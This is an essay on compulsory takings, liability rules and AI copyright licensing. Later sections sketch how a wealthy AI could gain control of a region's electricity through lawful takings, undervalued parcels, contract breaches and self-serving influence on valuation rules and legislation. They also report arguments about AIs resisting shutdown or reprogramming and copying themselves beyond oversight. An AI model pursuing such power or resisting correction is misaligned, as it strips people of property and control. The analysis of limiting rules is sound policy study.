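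A royalty based on revenue would solve one problem with fixed prices, because companies that earn more would pay more. At a rate of 1 per cent, a developer with $5 billion of revenue would pay $50 million and a start-up with $1 million would pay $10,000. But a company with billions of dollars from investors could train a model for its own use and owe no royalty, because it had sold nothing.

The proposal had stalled by October 2026. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the committee had promised a second paper on what AI systems produce by February but had not prepared it.

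The Delhi High Court considered a suit against OpenAI by the news agency ANI. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court thought that an injunction would harm millions of users, and that developing models would become unviable if companies needed licences from many sources. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes this as the first Indian decision to consider whether training infringes copyright. The order was only interim, and a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warned developers not to treat it as permission to use news for free.

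The US Copyright Office was more cautious about compulsory licensing than the Indian committee. In a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025, it recommended letting voluntary licensing develop without government intervention. If the market failed for particular kinds of work, the Office preferred to start with extended collective licensing, which lets one organisation license a whole category of works but allows individual owners to opt out. The Office advises Congress and cannot create such a licence itself.

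### Is it too hard to ask?

The main argument for a compulsory licence is that a developer can't negotiate with millions of owners, many of whom it couldn't find. The Anthropic settlement gives some idea of what finding them costs. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential owners, using contact details from more than 170 publishers and several authors' groups, and reached owners of 99.5 per cent of the books. It estimated its expenses at about $15 million, or $31 a book. Finding the owners of these registered books was cheap compared with paying them, but the owners of anonymous web pages and old photographs would be much harder to trace. Negotiating a price with each owner would also cost more than sending a notice.

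The holdout problem is less serious for AI training than at Guidacres, since a developer can leave out any novel whose author refuses or asks too much. A large publisher or news archive has more bargaining power, because leaving it out could noticeably weaken the model. Even so, a developer that can do without any particular owner's work has a weaker case for compulsion than a power company that needs an unbroken route.

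If no single book matters much, most authors bargaining alone could expect a low price for giving up their veto, and a statutory royalty might pay them more. BananaIP's *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India* suggests instead combining a clear exception for training with a statutory right for authors and creators.

Many creators want a veto for reasons other than price. Some don't want to help build a product that may compete with them. Others would agree only on conditions. One objector to the Anthropic settlement, for example, wanted the company's models to credit their sources. A blanket licence with no opt-out would override both groups' wishes. Other owners don't object. A reader of Writer Beware wrote that a relative whose scholarly books were in the settlement was happy both to have Claude use them in its answers and to receive compensation for the piracy.

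### Did the payment change anything?

Anthropic changed how it obtained books before the authors sued and before it paid any compensation. According to Alsup's ruling, it began buying printed books in bulk, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. Alsup held that this was lawful, but that buying a copy of a book later would not excuse pirating it earlier.

The settlement gives other developers a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them. Pirating a registered book may cost $3,000, while a second-hand copy may cost $10. But the author earns nothing from a second-hand sale, and under Alsup's reasoning the buyer may then train on the book for free. The price therefore discourages piracy but not training, and authors who object to training are no closer to stopping it.

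At the same price per work, a start-up with $10 million that had downloaded the same libraries would have owed 150 times its total funds. It might have settled for less, since plaintiffs can't collect money that a company doesn't have, but it would probably have struggled to attract investors. ROSS closed in early 2021, long before the courts decided its case, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Anthropic, by contrast, announced its $13 billion funding round within weeks of agreeing to settle. Large damages per work can thus protect owners better against small companies than against large ones, and may also protect large companies from small competitors.

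### How copying differs from taking a house

An author whose book a company copies can still sell it and license it to other developers, so her loss may be small even if the company gains a great deal. Copying even a million novels also leaves as many for everyone else, so it doesn't create the kind of shortage that 600 takings would create in a small town.

The harm to authors is more likely to come from competition. If a model trained on many romance novels can produce new ones cheaply, every romance novelist may earn less, including those whose books the developer never copied. Paying for a single book doesn't cover that loss, just as paying for a single house doesn't cover what a town loses when one person owns most of it. Chhabria considered this kind of harm when he said that training would often be illegal, but Alsup compared it to the competition that comes from teaching children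 to write.

Copying a book is also harder to refuse or undo than taking a house. A homeowner knows when someone wants her house, and a court can return it if the taking was unlawful. Authors often learn that a company has copied their work only after the company has trained a model on it. Anthropic can delete its pirated files, but removing one book's influence from a trained model is difficult, and retraining the model without the book could cost far more than the book is worth. A judge may then see damages as the only practical remedy, even if the law required the author's consent before the copying.

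## How could an AI with enormous wealth use these rules?

People at Anthropic decided which books to copy and what to offer the authors afterwards. An AI system could one day make such decisions itself, with far more money to spend. Who owned the money would partly determine what the system could take and who would have to pay.

In the simplest arrangement, a person or company owns the money and an AI manages it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and that those companies' leaders decide what happens to the systems. If an AI running a power company decided to take a farmer's land, the company would legally be the taker and would owe the compensation.

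An AI might also control money without having an identifiable owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They see no technical obstacle to letting an AI trade shares from bank accounts it controls. But it could not go to court in its own name, because AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision, lack legal personhood and the standing to sue, as Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law*. They could try to get around this by hiring people to act for them, a service several websites already offer.

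Finally, an AI might own property in its own name, as a company does. That would require new law, which Salib and Goldstein want legislators to pass.

### Why let an AI own property?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to prevent violent conflict between people and AIs that are at least as capable as people. If such an AI's goals differ from its makers' goals, the makers have a reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and it has a reason to stop them. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side gets 3,000 units of value if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

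The proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then, for example, sell people a vaccine formula in return for computing power to use for its own goals. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. This gives both sides a reason to keep trading if each believes the other will, but it does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first.

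None of these rights would let an AI take property without consent, and the argument depends on that. People benefit from each exchange because they can refuse a bad one. If an AI could take things at court-set prices that were too low, people would lose a little each time, and no number of exchanges would make peace worth more to them than an attack. Salib and Goldstein similarly write that if people were free to destroy AIs, people's contractual offers to them would resemble threats more than bargains. An owner would be in the same position with an AI that could take her house, since she might have to pay it not to.

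### Too poor or too rich to deter

Salib and Goldstein also think property would make AIs easier to punish. An AI that expects its makers to shut it down anyway risks little by breaking the law. If it has money and can trade, a court can fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, in proportion to the offence. Leibo and colleagues credit them with the argument that AIs with property have something to lose.

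How much an AI can lose by paying compensation depends on how much it has. Suppose a court orders it to pay $400,000 for destroying a house.

| The AI's assets | What the court can collect | Share of its assets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | None |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 100% |
| $2 million | $400,000 | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $400,000 | 0.00004% |

Giving property to an AI that has none makes compensation a deterrent, but compensation may deter the AI less as it grows richer. The AI with $100,000 stands to lose a lot by destroying one house, and no more than that by destroying ten.

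Leibo and colleagues suggest a remedy for AIs with too little money to compensate victims. In ancient Rome, slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and the fund's value capped the owner's liability. Similarly, a government could require each AI to have registered capital or insurance to cover harm it might cause. This would help victims collect compensation, but an AI with $1 trillion can already pay.

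An AI that rich still has a lot to lose if a penalty can take away the rest of its fortune or its permission to do business. Salib and Goldstein want such penalties for AIs that break rules against making themselves more powerful. They say ordinary damages "will not work" for these offences, because often nobody has been harmed yet. The penalty should instead reflect how far the offence helped the AI towards a position where nobody could control it. But these penalties would not apply to an AI that pays the court-set price for land it may lawfully take, because it has not committed an offence.

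Kolt, who teaches law and computer science, is less confident that penalties would deter AIs at all. Companies may not want to build AIs whose assets a court can confiscate. People may be unable to disable an AI more capable than they are. An AI's motives may also differ so much from those of people and companies that the threat of punishment has little effect.

### What an AI could take

None of these writers describes an AI using liability rules to accumulate power, but they do support the premises that AIs could control wealth, use contracts and courts, and influence the law. The rest of the scenario is an inference from how liability rules work when people and companies use them.

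An AI that wanted a particular house would usually have to buy it, like anyone else. But for other losses, the law often gives people only compensation. A judge may let a noisy or dirty plant keep running if it pays its neighbours, as in the Albany cement case. Someone injured in a car accident gets damages afterwards. A power company can take land for its lines, and an AI that managed the company could direct those takings.

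Contracts often work the same way. When someone breaks a contract, an American court usually awards money instead of ordering them to keep their promise. Salib and Goldstein rely on this remedy to make bargains between people and AIs trustworthy, so the most important right in their proposal is usually protected by a liability rule.

Suppose a hospital would lose $3 million if an AI-run company stopped supplying it with computing power, but could prove only $1.5 million of that loss in court. The company finds another use for the computing power that would earn it an extra $2 million. If it breaks the contract and pays damages, it gains $500,000, and the hospital is still left with a $1.5 million loss. Any company that cared only about profit would break the contract. A very rich AI might also break it for a use that earned nothing, such as a calculation it was curious about.

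### How speed would change takings

An AI's speed could matter as much as its wealth. If a company's staff needed $50,000 worth of time to find a possible taking and prepare the case for it, the company would ignore one that would earn $20,000 before counting that time. An AI that could do the same work for $500 would go ahead, and could then look for thousands more.

It could also choose the properties that courts undervalue. Suppose 1,000 houses are each worth $400,000, both to their owners and on the market. Official valuers put half of them at $350,000 and half at $450,000. A government that took all 1,000 for a reservoir would pay $400 million, which is what they are worth in total. An AI that could predict the valuations and was free to choose would take only the 500 undervalued houses. It would pay $175 million for property worth $200 million, and the owners would lose the other $25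 million. The AI would not need any use for the houses, because it could resell them at a profit.

In practice no taker has that much freedom. An AI-run power company might come closest, because it could compare thousands of routes for a line and propose the one where valuations were lowest relative to what the land was worth. Regulators would still have to approve the route.

The AI's predictions could be especially accurate if the valuers used similar software. Kolt expects AI agents that draft laws and decide cases to depend on a small number of underlying models, so agents that seem independent could share the same biases. An AI built on the same model as the official valuer might therefore predict the price correctly before the valuer had seen the house.

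### Who has more influence over the price?

Owners and takers can dispute the price in court, and an AI's resources would also help it there. Suppose an AI-run power company expects to take 1,000 similar properties, and a favourable ruling in the first case would lower the price of each by $20,000. Winning is worth $20 million to the company and only $20,000 to the first owner, so the company can afford much better experts. If the owner had to spend $30,000 to defend her valuation, she would do better to accept the lower price, even if she were certain to win.

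Any company that takes a lot of land has this advantage, and a very rich one can also pay for appeals. But AI could help owners too, because legal software might cut the cost of an owner's defence to a few hundred dollars. Owners of similar houses could also share their evidence, and some jurisdictions make the taker pay the owner's reasonable legal costs.

An AI might have more influence earlier, when officials write the rules. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with it, and that some American judges have used it for legal research and drafting. Kolt warns that an AI in such a role could favour itself, for example by loosening cryptocurrency regulations that restrict its transactions. Similarly, if an AI persuaded officials to adopt a land valuation formula that lowered valuations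 by 5 per cent, it would save $20,000 on every $400,000 house it took.

Kolt's main real example is much less sinister. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document that guides the behaviour of its Claude models and credits several of them with helping to write it. Kolt points out that the company invited the models to help, so they did not scheme to get this role.

### From lawful takings to control

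Suppose an AI manages $1 trillion for an investment company. It buys a power company, and regulators approve the sale. It then buys land for data centres and uses the power company's right of eminent domain to run lines to them. When neighbours complain about the noise, a judge lets the data centres stay open and sets damages, which the AI pays. The AI also breaks some of the power company's contracts to supply local factories with electricity, and pays damages for that too.

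Most of the people affected would receive money, and some might be glad of it. But the AI would then decide which businesses in the region got electricity, and it would not have paid anyone for that control, just as someone who takes most of a town pays only for the houses. The AI would gain most of this control through voluntary purchases. The liability rules would matter when someone could have stopped the AI by refusing, but had a right only to compensation.

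Kolt supports part of this reasoning. Kolt writes that AI agents, perhaps billions of them, may rapidly make small decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together, even if every agent obeys the law. Kolt also compares them to corporations, which gained legal recognition and became powerful enough to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest. The comparison also offers some reassurance, because legislators and courts have centuries of practice restraining corporations, though Kolt calls their record mixed.

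Salib and Goldstein accept that property rights could make some AIs more dangerous. A moderately powerful AI might use its rights to become so powerful that it no longer feared a conflict with people or gained anything from trading with them. They think this is less likely than the conflict their proposal would prevent, and suggest forbidding AIs from investing in weapons or political influence. Such a ban would not obviously cover land, power lines or electricity contracts.

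### Would the AI care about the price?

A court-set price restrains an AI only if the AI has another use for the money. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many, so it always wants more computing power. Like the philanthropist with an unlimited number of people to vaccinate, it gives up something it wants whenever it pays for a house, however rich it is.

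The AI would still take a house if the land helped it find more primes than the money it had to pay would, no matter how much the owner lost. Because it could always use more resources, it would never stop looking for property that courts had undervalued.

An AI with a limited goal could take much less property than the prime-number AI. Suppose it has $1 trillion and only wants dark skies above one telescope. It could pay for every house whose lights spoiled the view and still have more money than it could use, so raising the price from $400,000 to $4 million per house would not give it a reason to stop. But it would leave everyone else's property alone.

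Money could also lose its value for an AI whose goal has no limit. Salib and Goldstein expect a shortage of chips or energy to hold AIs back. If chip makers had already sold everything they could produce for the next two years, the prime-number AI could not turn another $400,000 into computing power during that time. It might pay many times that amount for a site whose electricity connection let it use chips it already had.

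The court-set price matters to an AI that wants control as long as the money could buy more control elsewhere. The price may stop mattering when one parcel would complete the AI's control of a region's electricity, because a court would value that parcel as ordinary land.

Developers could try to make AIs respect the law for its own sake. Kolt contrasts two views of why people obey the law. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a healthy legal system also use its rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An AI that reasoned like the bad man would pirate books whenever the expected damages were low enough, while one that used the law as a standard would not, because piracy is illegal even if the pirate can afford to pay. But either AI could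 take a farmer's land through a power company, since the law permits that in return for compensation.

### What stands in the way?

An AI would rarely have the right to take what it wanted, and this is the simplest objection to the scenario. Rich companies have often failed to get land they could easily have paid for. Xcel Energy, for example, failed to do so in Colorado. Letting AIs own property would not give them the power of eminent domain, so an AI would still need to control a power company or railway, or persuade a public agency to act for it. Causing pollution or noise and paying damages is also an uncertain route, because a judge can order the nuisance to stop.

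Legislatures could also change the rules, as many American states did after *Kelo*. Salib and Goldstein note that a future government could tax AIs so heavily that their property rights meant little, although this would also destroy the benefits of trading with them. They worry that withdrawing rights might be hard once AIs had become part of everyday life, but they expect people to unite if AIs did something frightening, such as trying to seize power. Lawful takings might never provoke that reaction, because each would look like an ordinary land dispute. Officials might not notice the pattern until the AI had considerable influence over them.

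Another objection is that the wealth would belong to people, who could overrule the AI. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that property law could assign human owners even to AIs that seem to have none. If only one person or company used the server an AI ran on, that person or company would own the AI. If the AI ran on a large cloud provider's servers, the first person to gain access to its code and take custody of it could become the owner. If an AI was not worth the trouble of capturing, the government could offer a bounty. Fagan's main concern is that ownerless AIs would escape tax, but the same rules would also give courts someone to hold responsible.

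An owner might not supervise the AI. Leibo and colleagues point out that owners may escape liability for an AI's decisions by arguing that they did not control or foresee those decisions. If a taking were lawful, the owner would not need that defence, because the AI would already have paid what the law required. If the takings were profitable, the owner would have little reason to stop them.

### Would AIs defend property?

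AIs might have reasons of their own to leave people's property alone. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if a group of AIs seized everything people owned, each AI would have to wonder whether it would be next. Even AIs that kept their property would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. As a comparison, Assadi points out that the other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take all of Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that it would destroy trust in property rights and ruin the economy.

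Salib and Goldstein's argument works in the long run only if people can still do work that AIs find worth buying. Assadi's argument doesn't need that assumption, because seizing people's investments would alarm other AIs even if people did no useful work and lived entirely off those investments. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money and buy them, which would be safer than a revolution.

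Assadi admits that the argument would fail if one AI became so dominant that it had nobody to fear. It would also fail if AIs could coordinate well enough to keep the peace among themselves without property rights, or if they agreed to respect only property owned by AIs. Assadi considers these outcomes less likely if AIs join the human economy gradually. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent.

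A sceptical forum post, *on owning galaxies*, treats the last of these exceptions as a serious possibility. AIs might agree to respect each other's property but leave people out of the agreement. Assadi answers that very unequal parties often live safely under the same law. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his stock. This comparison is reassuring only while the same courts protect both parties, so it would be less reassuring if AIs had their own courts.

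The forum post also suggests that an AI could respect property rights in name while still getting people to sign their property away in a legally binding way. AIs that could vote would not need signatures, because an AI majority could tax land so heavily that most people would have to sell. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights.

Assadi's essay is about violent seizure, which would make every owner afraid. Governments have used eminent domain for centuries without causing that kind of fear, so an AI that took particular houses and paid the court-set price might not worry other AIs much. They would have more reason to object if the same rule let a richer AI take their data centres. So they might support a law that required an owner's consent for taking a data centre but only compensation for taking a house.

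## Which rules would limit a very rich taker?

The simplest way to restrain a rich taker is to charge more. Suppose a court charges ten times the value of a $400,000 house. Few people could pay $4 million for it, but by the earlier formula a trillionaire would still take it for a benefit of only 0.000004. If his fortune grew to $10 trillion, a benefit of 0.0000004 would be enough, the same as if he had $1 trillion and the court charged the ordinary price.

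Charging a fixed multiple of a property's value stops deterring takers once they are rich enough, and so does adding Calabresi and Melamed's "kicker" if it is a fixed sum. To deter the trillionaire as strongly as $400,000 deters someone with $2 million, a court would have to charge $200 billion, or 500,000 times the house's value.

### A price that grows with the taker

A court could instead add a charge of 1 per cent of the taker's wealth to the ordinary compensation. The table shows how much benefit each taker would then need from the house to make taking it worthwhile.

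| Taker's wealth | $400,000 | $4 million | $400,000 plus 1% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.223 | Cannot pay | 0.236 |
| $1 billion | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0000004 | 0.000004 | 0.010 |

With the 1 per cent charge, the benefit needed never falls below about 0.01, however rich the taker becomes. The charge also accumulates over repeated takings. If each house cost the trillionaire 1 per cent of his remaining wealth, taking 600 houses would leave him with only about $2.4 billion, whereas paying ten times their value would cost him $2.4 billion in total.

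But a court would have to decide what counts as one taking. If he presented the 600 houses as a single project and paid the charge once, it would average about $16.7 million a house, and each house he added would lower that average.

A charge based on the taker's wealth is also unrelated to the harm. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion needs a strip of land for a power line that would earn it $5 million, and the owner would accept $400,000. A $10 billion charge would stop the line. Yet the company cares only about profit, so the ordinary price would deter it as much as it would a poorer company. The charge makes sense for someone who takes houses on a whim, but a court can't always tell that person from a taker seeking profit.

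The government would probably have to keep the money. If the owner received it, people might buy houses hoping that a trillionaire would take them.

### Taking away the gain

A court could make the taker hand over whatever he gained. If a developer pays $400,000 for a lot and makes $500,000 from it, the court would take the other $100,000. He would then have no financial reason to take the lot, and the court wouldn't need to know how rich he was. But he would also have no financial reason to take property when doing so would do more good than harm. The court would also have to work out how much he gained from the taking, which would be hard if, for example, he used the lot as a car park for his hotel and only part of the hotel's profit came from it.

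This remedy fails when the taker wants something other than money. A billionaire who takes a house for its view earns nothing that a court could confiscate. The court could charge him the most he would pay, which was $9.95 million in the earlier example, but only he knows that figure and he has every reason to understate it. An AI that took the last parcel it needed to control a region's electricity might never raise its prices, and then it would have no profit for a court to confiscate either.

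### Should payments depend on wealth at all?

*Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* explains that American courts don't normally consider a defendant's finances when they set ordinary compensation. Economists disagree about whether wealth should matter, partly because they have different reasons in mind.

One reason to fine rich people more is that poor people can't pay large fines. In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) found that a government using only fines should fine a rich group more than a poor one, even in a model where people value an extra dollar equally at every level of wealth.

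Some economists had argued that the best fine could be a person's entire wealth, because the government could then save money by catching very few offenders. Polinsky and Shavell (1991) showed in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that when some people are richer than others, the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest people and may be lower than that of most people.

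Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm. A $1 million fine with a one-in-1,000 chance of being caught costs a millionaire $1,000 on average, but someone with only $10,000 loses $10 on average. If the government instead catches one offender in ten and fines everyone $10,000, both expect to lose $1,000. Keeping the $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would cost the millionaire $100,000 on average, far more than the harm. This reasoning matters less for takings, because someone who takes a house through a court or agency does so openly and doesn't need to be caught.

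Wealth may also matter because rich people mind losing a dollar less than poorer people do. Arlen (1992), in *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?*, considered people whose attitude to risk depends on their wealth. Curran (1997), in *Optimal Techniques of Redistribution*, says Arlen argued that the case for leaving redistribution to taxes does not hold for such people. Curran thinks Arlen was mistaken and credits two other economists with explaining why.

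Miceli and Segerson (1995), in *Defining Efficient Care*, found that the right level of care and the right damages do not depend on wealth if people can buy fairly priced insurance and the government can redistribute money in some other way. As Curran explains, a government can achieve its three goals of fair distribution, low accident costs and good incentives if it controls the standard of care, the damages and a separate payment between the parties that doesn't depend on whether an accident happens. Arlen's model in effect set the damages and the separate payment at zero, so the standard of care had to serve all three goals, and the best standard depended on the injurer's wealth.

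The disagreement therefore depends on whether governments can tax a trillionaire effectively. Insurance is also less useful for takings than for accidents, since no insurer would want to cover a payment its customer could choose to incur.

### Why is there no law for the rich?

Many legal scholars want higher taxes on people above some level of wealth, and many also want ordinary legal rules to reduce inequality. In *Law for the Rich*, Raskolnikov (2025) asks why nobody combines the two ideas by proposing property, contract or company law that is harsher only for the rich. For example, in many American states, someone who openly occupies another person's land for ten or twenty years can become its owner. A law for the rich could shorten that period to a few years when the owner is rich and the occupier is not.

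Raskolnikov thinks such rules would be practical, and finds no convincing philosophical or economic objection to them that would not also apply to taxes or other redistributive rules. The most likely obstacle is that most people would find them unfair. Professional sports leagues redistribute money between teams and have other rules to make teams more equal, but those other rules have less obvious effects, spread the burden widely and don't change the basic game. A law for the rich would have obvious effects and burden only a few people, and it might violate the principle that the law is the same for everyone. Raskolnikov concludes that such a law is not a plausible alternative to taxes.

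The closest existing practice is the day fine, a penalty based on the offender's daily income, which 43 countries use. But Raskolnikov points out that the rule is the same for everyone and only the penalty varies with income, and that most of these countries use day fines only for crimes. A wealth-based charge for lawful takings would go further, because the taker would have broken no rule. Its supporters could answer that they want to make the price equally effective for everyone, not to redistribute money.

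### Speeding fines in Finland

Finland introduced day fines in 1921, partly for fairness and partly because the government feared that inflation would erode fixed fines, as it had eroded Rome's fine of 25 asses. Drivers who exceed the speed limit by 7 to 20 km/h pay a fixed €140 to €200. Faster drivers receive day fines, usually ten to twelve just above that threshold. The police calculate the value of one day fine by subtracting €255 from the driver's net monthly income, dividing by 60 and deducting €3 for each dependant. Ten day fines cost a driver with no dependants €500 if they take home €3,255 a month, and €5,000 if they take home €30,255. There is no maximum, and the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen received a fine of about €120,000 in 2019.

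The threat of these larger fines did not seem to make drivers slow down, even those with the highest incomes. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, used police and tax records to check whether many drivers stayed just below the threshold to avoid the fines. The number of drivers at each speed changed smoothly across the threshold, including among the highest earners.

But receiving a larger fine did affect what some drivers did next. Kaila compared drivers just above the threshold with drivers just below it, who had driven at almost the same speed but paid less.

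| Income group | Average net monthly income | Increase in fine | Change in share reoffending within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | €1,011 | €52 | +0.1 percentage points |
| Second quarter | €1,951 | €103 | −2.4 points |
| Third quarter | €2,625 | €187 | −2.8 points |
| Highest quarter | €4,746 | €499 | −4.5 points |

In the highest quarter, reoffending fell by almost a third. The estimates for the other groups are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Across all drivers, Kaila found that fines about €200 larger reduced reoffending by about 15 per cent, but the effect was no longer significant a year later.

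Kaila thinks drivers don't understand the system until they receive a fine. In Germany, where a simpler schedule applies to everyone, another study found that drivers do keep just below the speeds at which fines rise. Kaila estimates that an increase of €215 for everyone would prevent as much reoffending in Finland as the current system, but it would quadruple the increase for the poorest quarter.

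This study supports the idea that it takes a larger payment to influence richer people. It is weak evidence about the very rich, since the highest-earning quarter took home less than €5,000 a month on average. A taker planning to take houses would also have lawyers who knew the price in advance, so the confusion that affects drivers would matter less. A trillionaire with little taxable income would pay only a small fine.

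In *Income-Based Fines*, Payne and Kaila tested several possible justifications for Finland's income-based speeding fines. They found that the harm from additional speeding falls as the offender's income rises, so the harm doesn't justify charging rich drivers more. In a survey, people were on average willing to give up €144 million of government revenue to have income-based fines, but they cared little how steeply the fines rose or how drivers responded. Payne and Kaila conclude that fines should depend somewhat on income, but less than Finland's largest fines do.

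### Fines based on turnover

The European Union's AI Act sets maximum fines for companies as a share of their turnover. A company that uses a prohibited AI practice can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher (*Chapter XII Penalties*). For providers of general-purpose AI models, the maximum is 3 per cent or €15 million (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

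A model provider with €40 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of €1.2 billion. But the maximum rises with turnover, not wealth, so a provider with €1 trillion in assets and no sales could be fined at most €15 million, or 0.0015 per cent of its assets. Stan reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. A company can't lift that restriction by paying more, so a rich company may worry about it more than about the fine.

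Large charges on companies also affect people who are not very rich. Raskolnikov cites an estimate that the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans held 38.9 per cent of all shares in 2019, and the next 9 per cent held 46.1 per cent. To target the rich more precisely, Raskolnikov suggests applying special rules to large private companies and to companies owned by private equity funds.

### Asking every owner, or most of them

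An owner's right to refuse to sell doesn't weaken as the taker gets richer. A trillionaire can still offer far more than anyone else, so many owners will sell, but only at a price they accept.

The main drawback of requiring every owner's consent is that some useful projects will fail. Georgia Power's new line needs more than 300 parcels. Even if each of 300 owners were 99 per cent likely to agree, and each decided independently, the chance that all would agree would be only about 5 per cent. Some owners would also hold out for more money.

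India's land acquisition act of 2013 requires at least 80 per cent of the families who own the land to consent when the government takes it for a private company. The threshold is 70 per cent for public-private partnerships, and the government's own projects need no such consent. The act also sets compensation at two to four times market value in the countryside and at least twice market value in towns.

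A threshold like this can raise the price a great deal. In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 homes, the owners' minimums rose evenly from $300,000 to $800,000. A taker making everyone the same offer would have to pay $700,000 a home to persuade 800 of them, more than twice the court-set price. No single owner could block the project, because it would take 201 refusals to do so.

The other 200 would still lose their homes for an average of $50,000 less than their minimums. They are the people most attached to their homes, so a majority vote protects them least. If the taker could pay $700,000 to those who agreed and only $300,000 to those who refused, the average loss would rise to $450,000. The law would therefore have to guarantee everyone the same price.

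A taker could also manipulate the vote. If 100 homeowners all refused to leave, he could add 400 neighbouring plots whose owners were eager to sell, and he would have 80 per cent support. He could also buy plots in advance and vote for his own project unless the law excluded them. In India, farm labourers and tenants who may lose their livelihoods do not count towards the 80 per cent unless they own some of the land. Politicians can also weaken the threshold. In 2014 the Indian government issued an emergency order exempting several kinds of project, including industrial corridors. The order lapsed the next year, but some states then adopted similar exemptions.

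### Public purposes, caps and minimum holdings

Courts can also refuse takings that lack a public purpose, whatever the taker offers to pay. This limit is weak if judges count promised jobs and investment as public benefits, as they did in *Poletown* and *Kelo*, because a trillionaire can promise more than anyone else. *Hathcock*'s stricter test avoids this problem, but it can stop a project that would revive a poor town, and it would still allow takings for power lines and railways that a rich company controls.

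A legislature could instead cap the number of properties one person may take, for example at ten homes in the same town within ten years. In the 1,000-home town, that cap would stop the taker long before he caused a serious shortage or gained control.

A cap on takings would need an exemption for a project like a reservoir that required taking 600 homes, and a rich taker would lobby for one too. The cap also wouldn't prevent him from buying the homes. A cap on ownership would, but it would also stop willing owners from selling to him when he was the highest bidder.

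The strictest limit is an inalienable minimum holding, which nobody could take or buy. A town could reserve 500 of its homes permanently for owners who live in them and own no others. No taker could then own a majority, however much he offered. The reserved homes would probably sell for less, because their owners could not sell to investors. If the law forbade all transfers, the owners couldn't move without giving up their homes, and banks wouldn't accept the homes as security for loans. Native American trust land has a similar problem, because its owners generally need federal approval to sell or mortgage it.

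A legislature could protect the minimum holding from compulsory taking but let its owner sell it. That would avoid most of these drawbacks, though a trillionaire could then buy the homes one at a time.

### Taking land from large owners

Rules that protect every owner also protect someone who already owns most of a town. In the 1960s Hawaii's legislature found that 72 private landowners held 47 per cent of the state's land, while the state and federal governments held nearly all the rest. Many families owned their houses but had to lease the land underneath. The large landowners said they had been unwilling to sell because of the federal taxes they would owe.

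A 1967 law let these families ask a state agency, the Hawaii Housing Authority, to take the land and sell it to them. The agency could consider taking the land once 25 tenants in a development had applied, or tenants on half the lots if that was fewer. The landowners received either a negotiated price or one set by a court. The agency could lend a tenant up to 90 per cent of the cost, but could not sell anyone more than one lot.

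Trustees of a large estate challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that breaking up concentrated ownership was a legitimate public purpose, even though the land went to private buyers. In her *Kelo* dissent 21 years later, she wrote that the Hawaiian case was different because the concentrated ownership had itself been harming the public.

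In Hawaii, the liability rule helped people who could never have forced a sale themselves. The trillionaire's 600 tenants could use a similar law to buy their homes, and he could not stop them by refusing every offer. Abolishing compulsory purchase to protect small owners from him would also remove this remedy. But keeping it leaves ordinary people's homes at risk, as in *Kelo*, where the majority relied on *Midkiff* when it allowed the city to take them.

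### One taker or many?

A taker can try to avoid caps and wealth-based charges by dividing his assets among companies. Sixty companies could each take ten homes without exceeding a cap of ten. If each company had $500,000, a 1 per cent charge would be only $5,000. To prevent this, the law would have to add together the assets and takings of everyone acting for the same person. Raskolnikov argues that rules aimed at the rich would be no easier to avoid than taxes that use the same thresholds, and notes that American tax law already defines related parties broadly. But tax authorities don't always find the real owner.

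AI systems would make takers harder to count because they can copy themselves. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's internet connection. Months later, nobody can work out which AI used a defence contractor's network without permission, or whether there had been one AI or eighteen. If the original and each copy counted as separate takers, a cap of ten homes per taker would allow them to take 180 in total.

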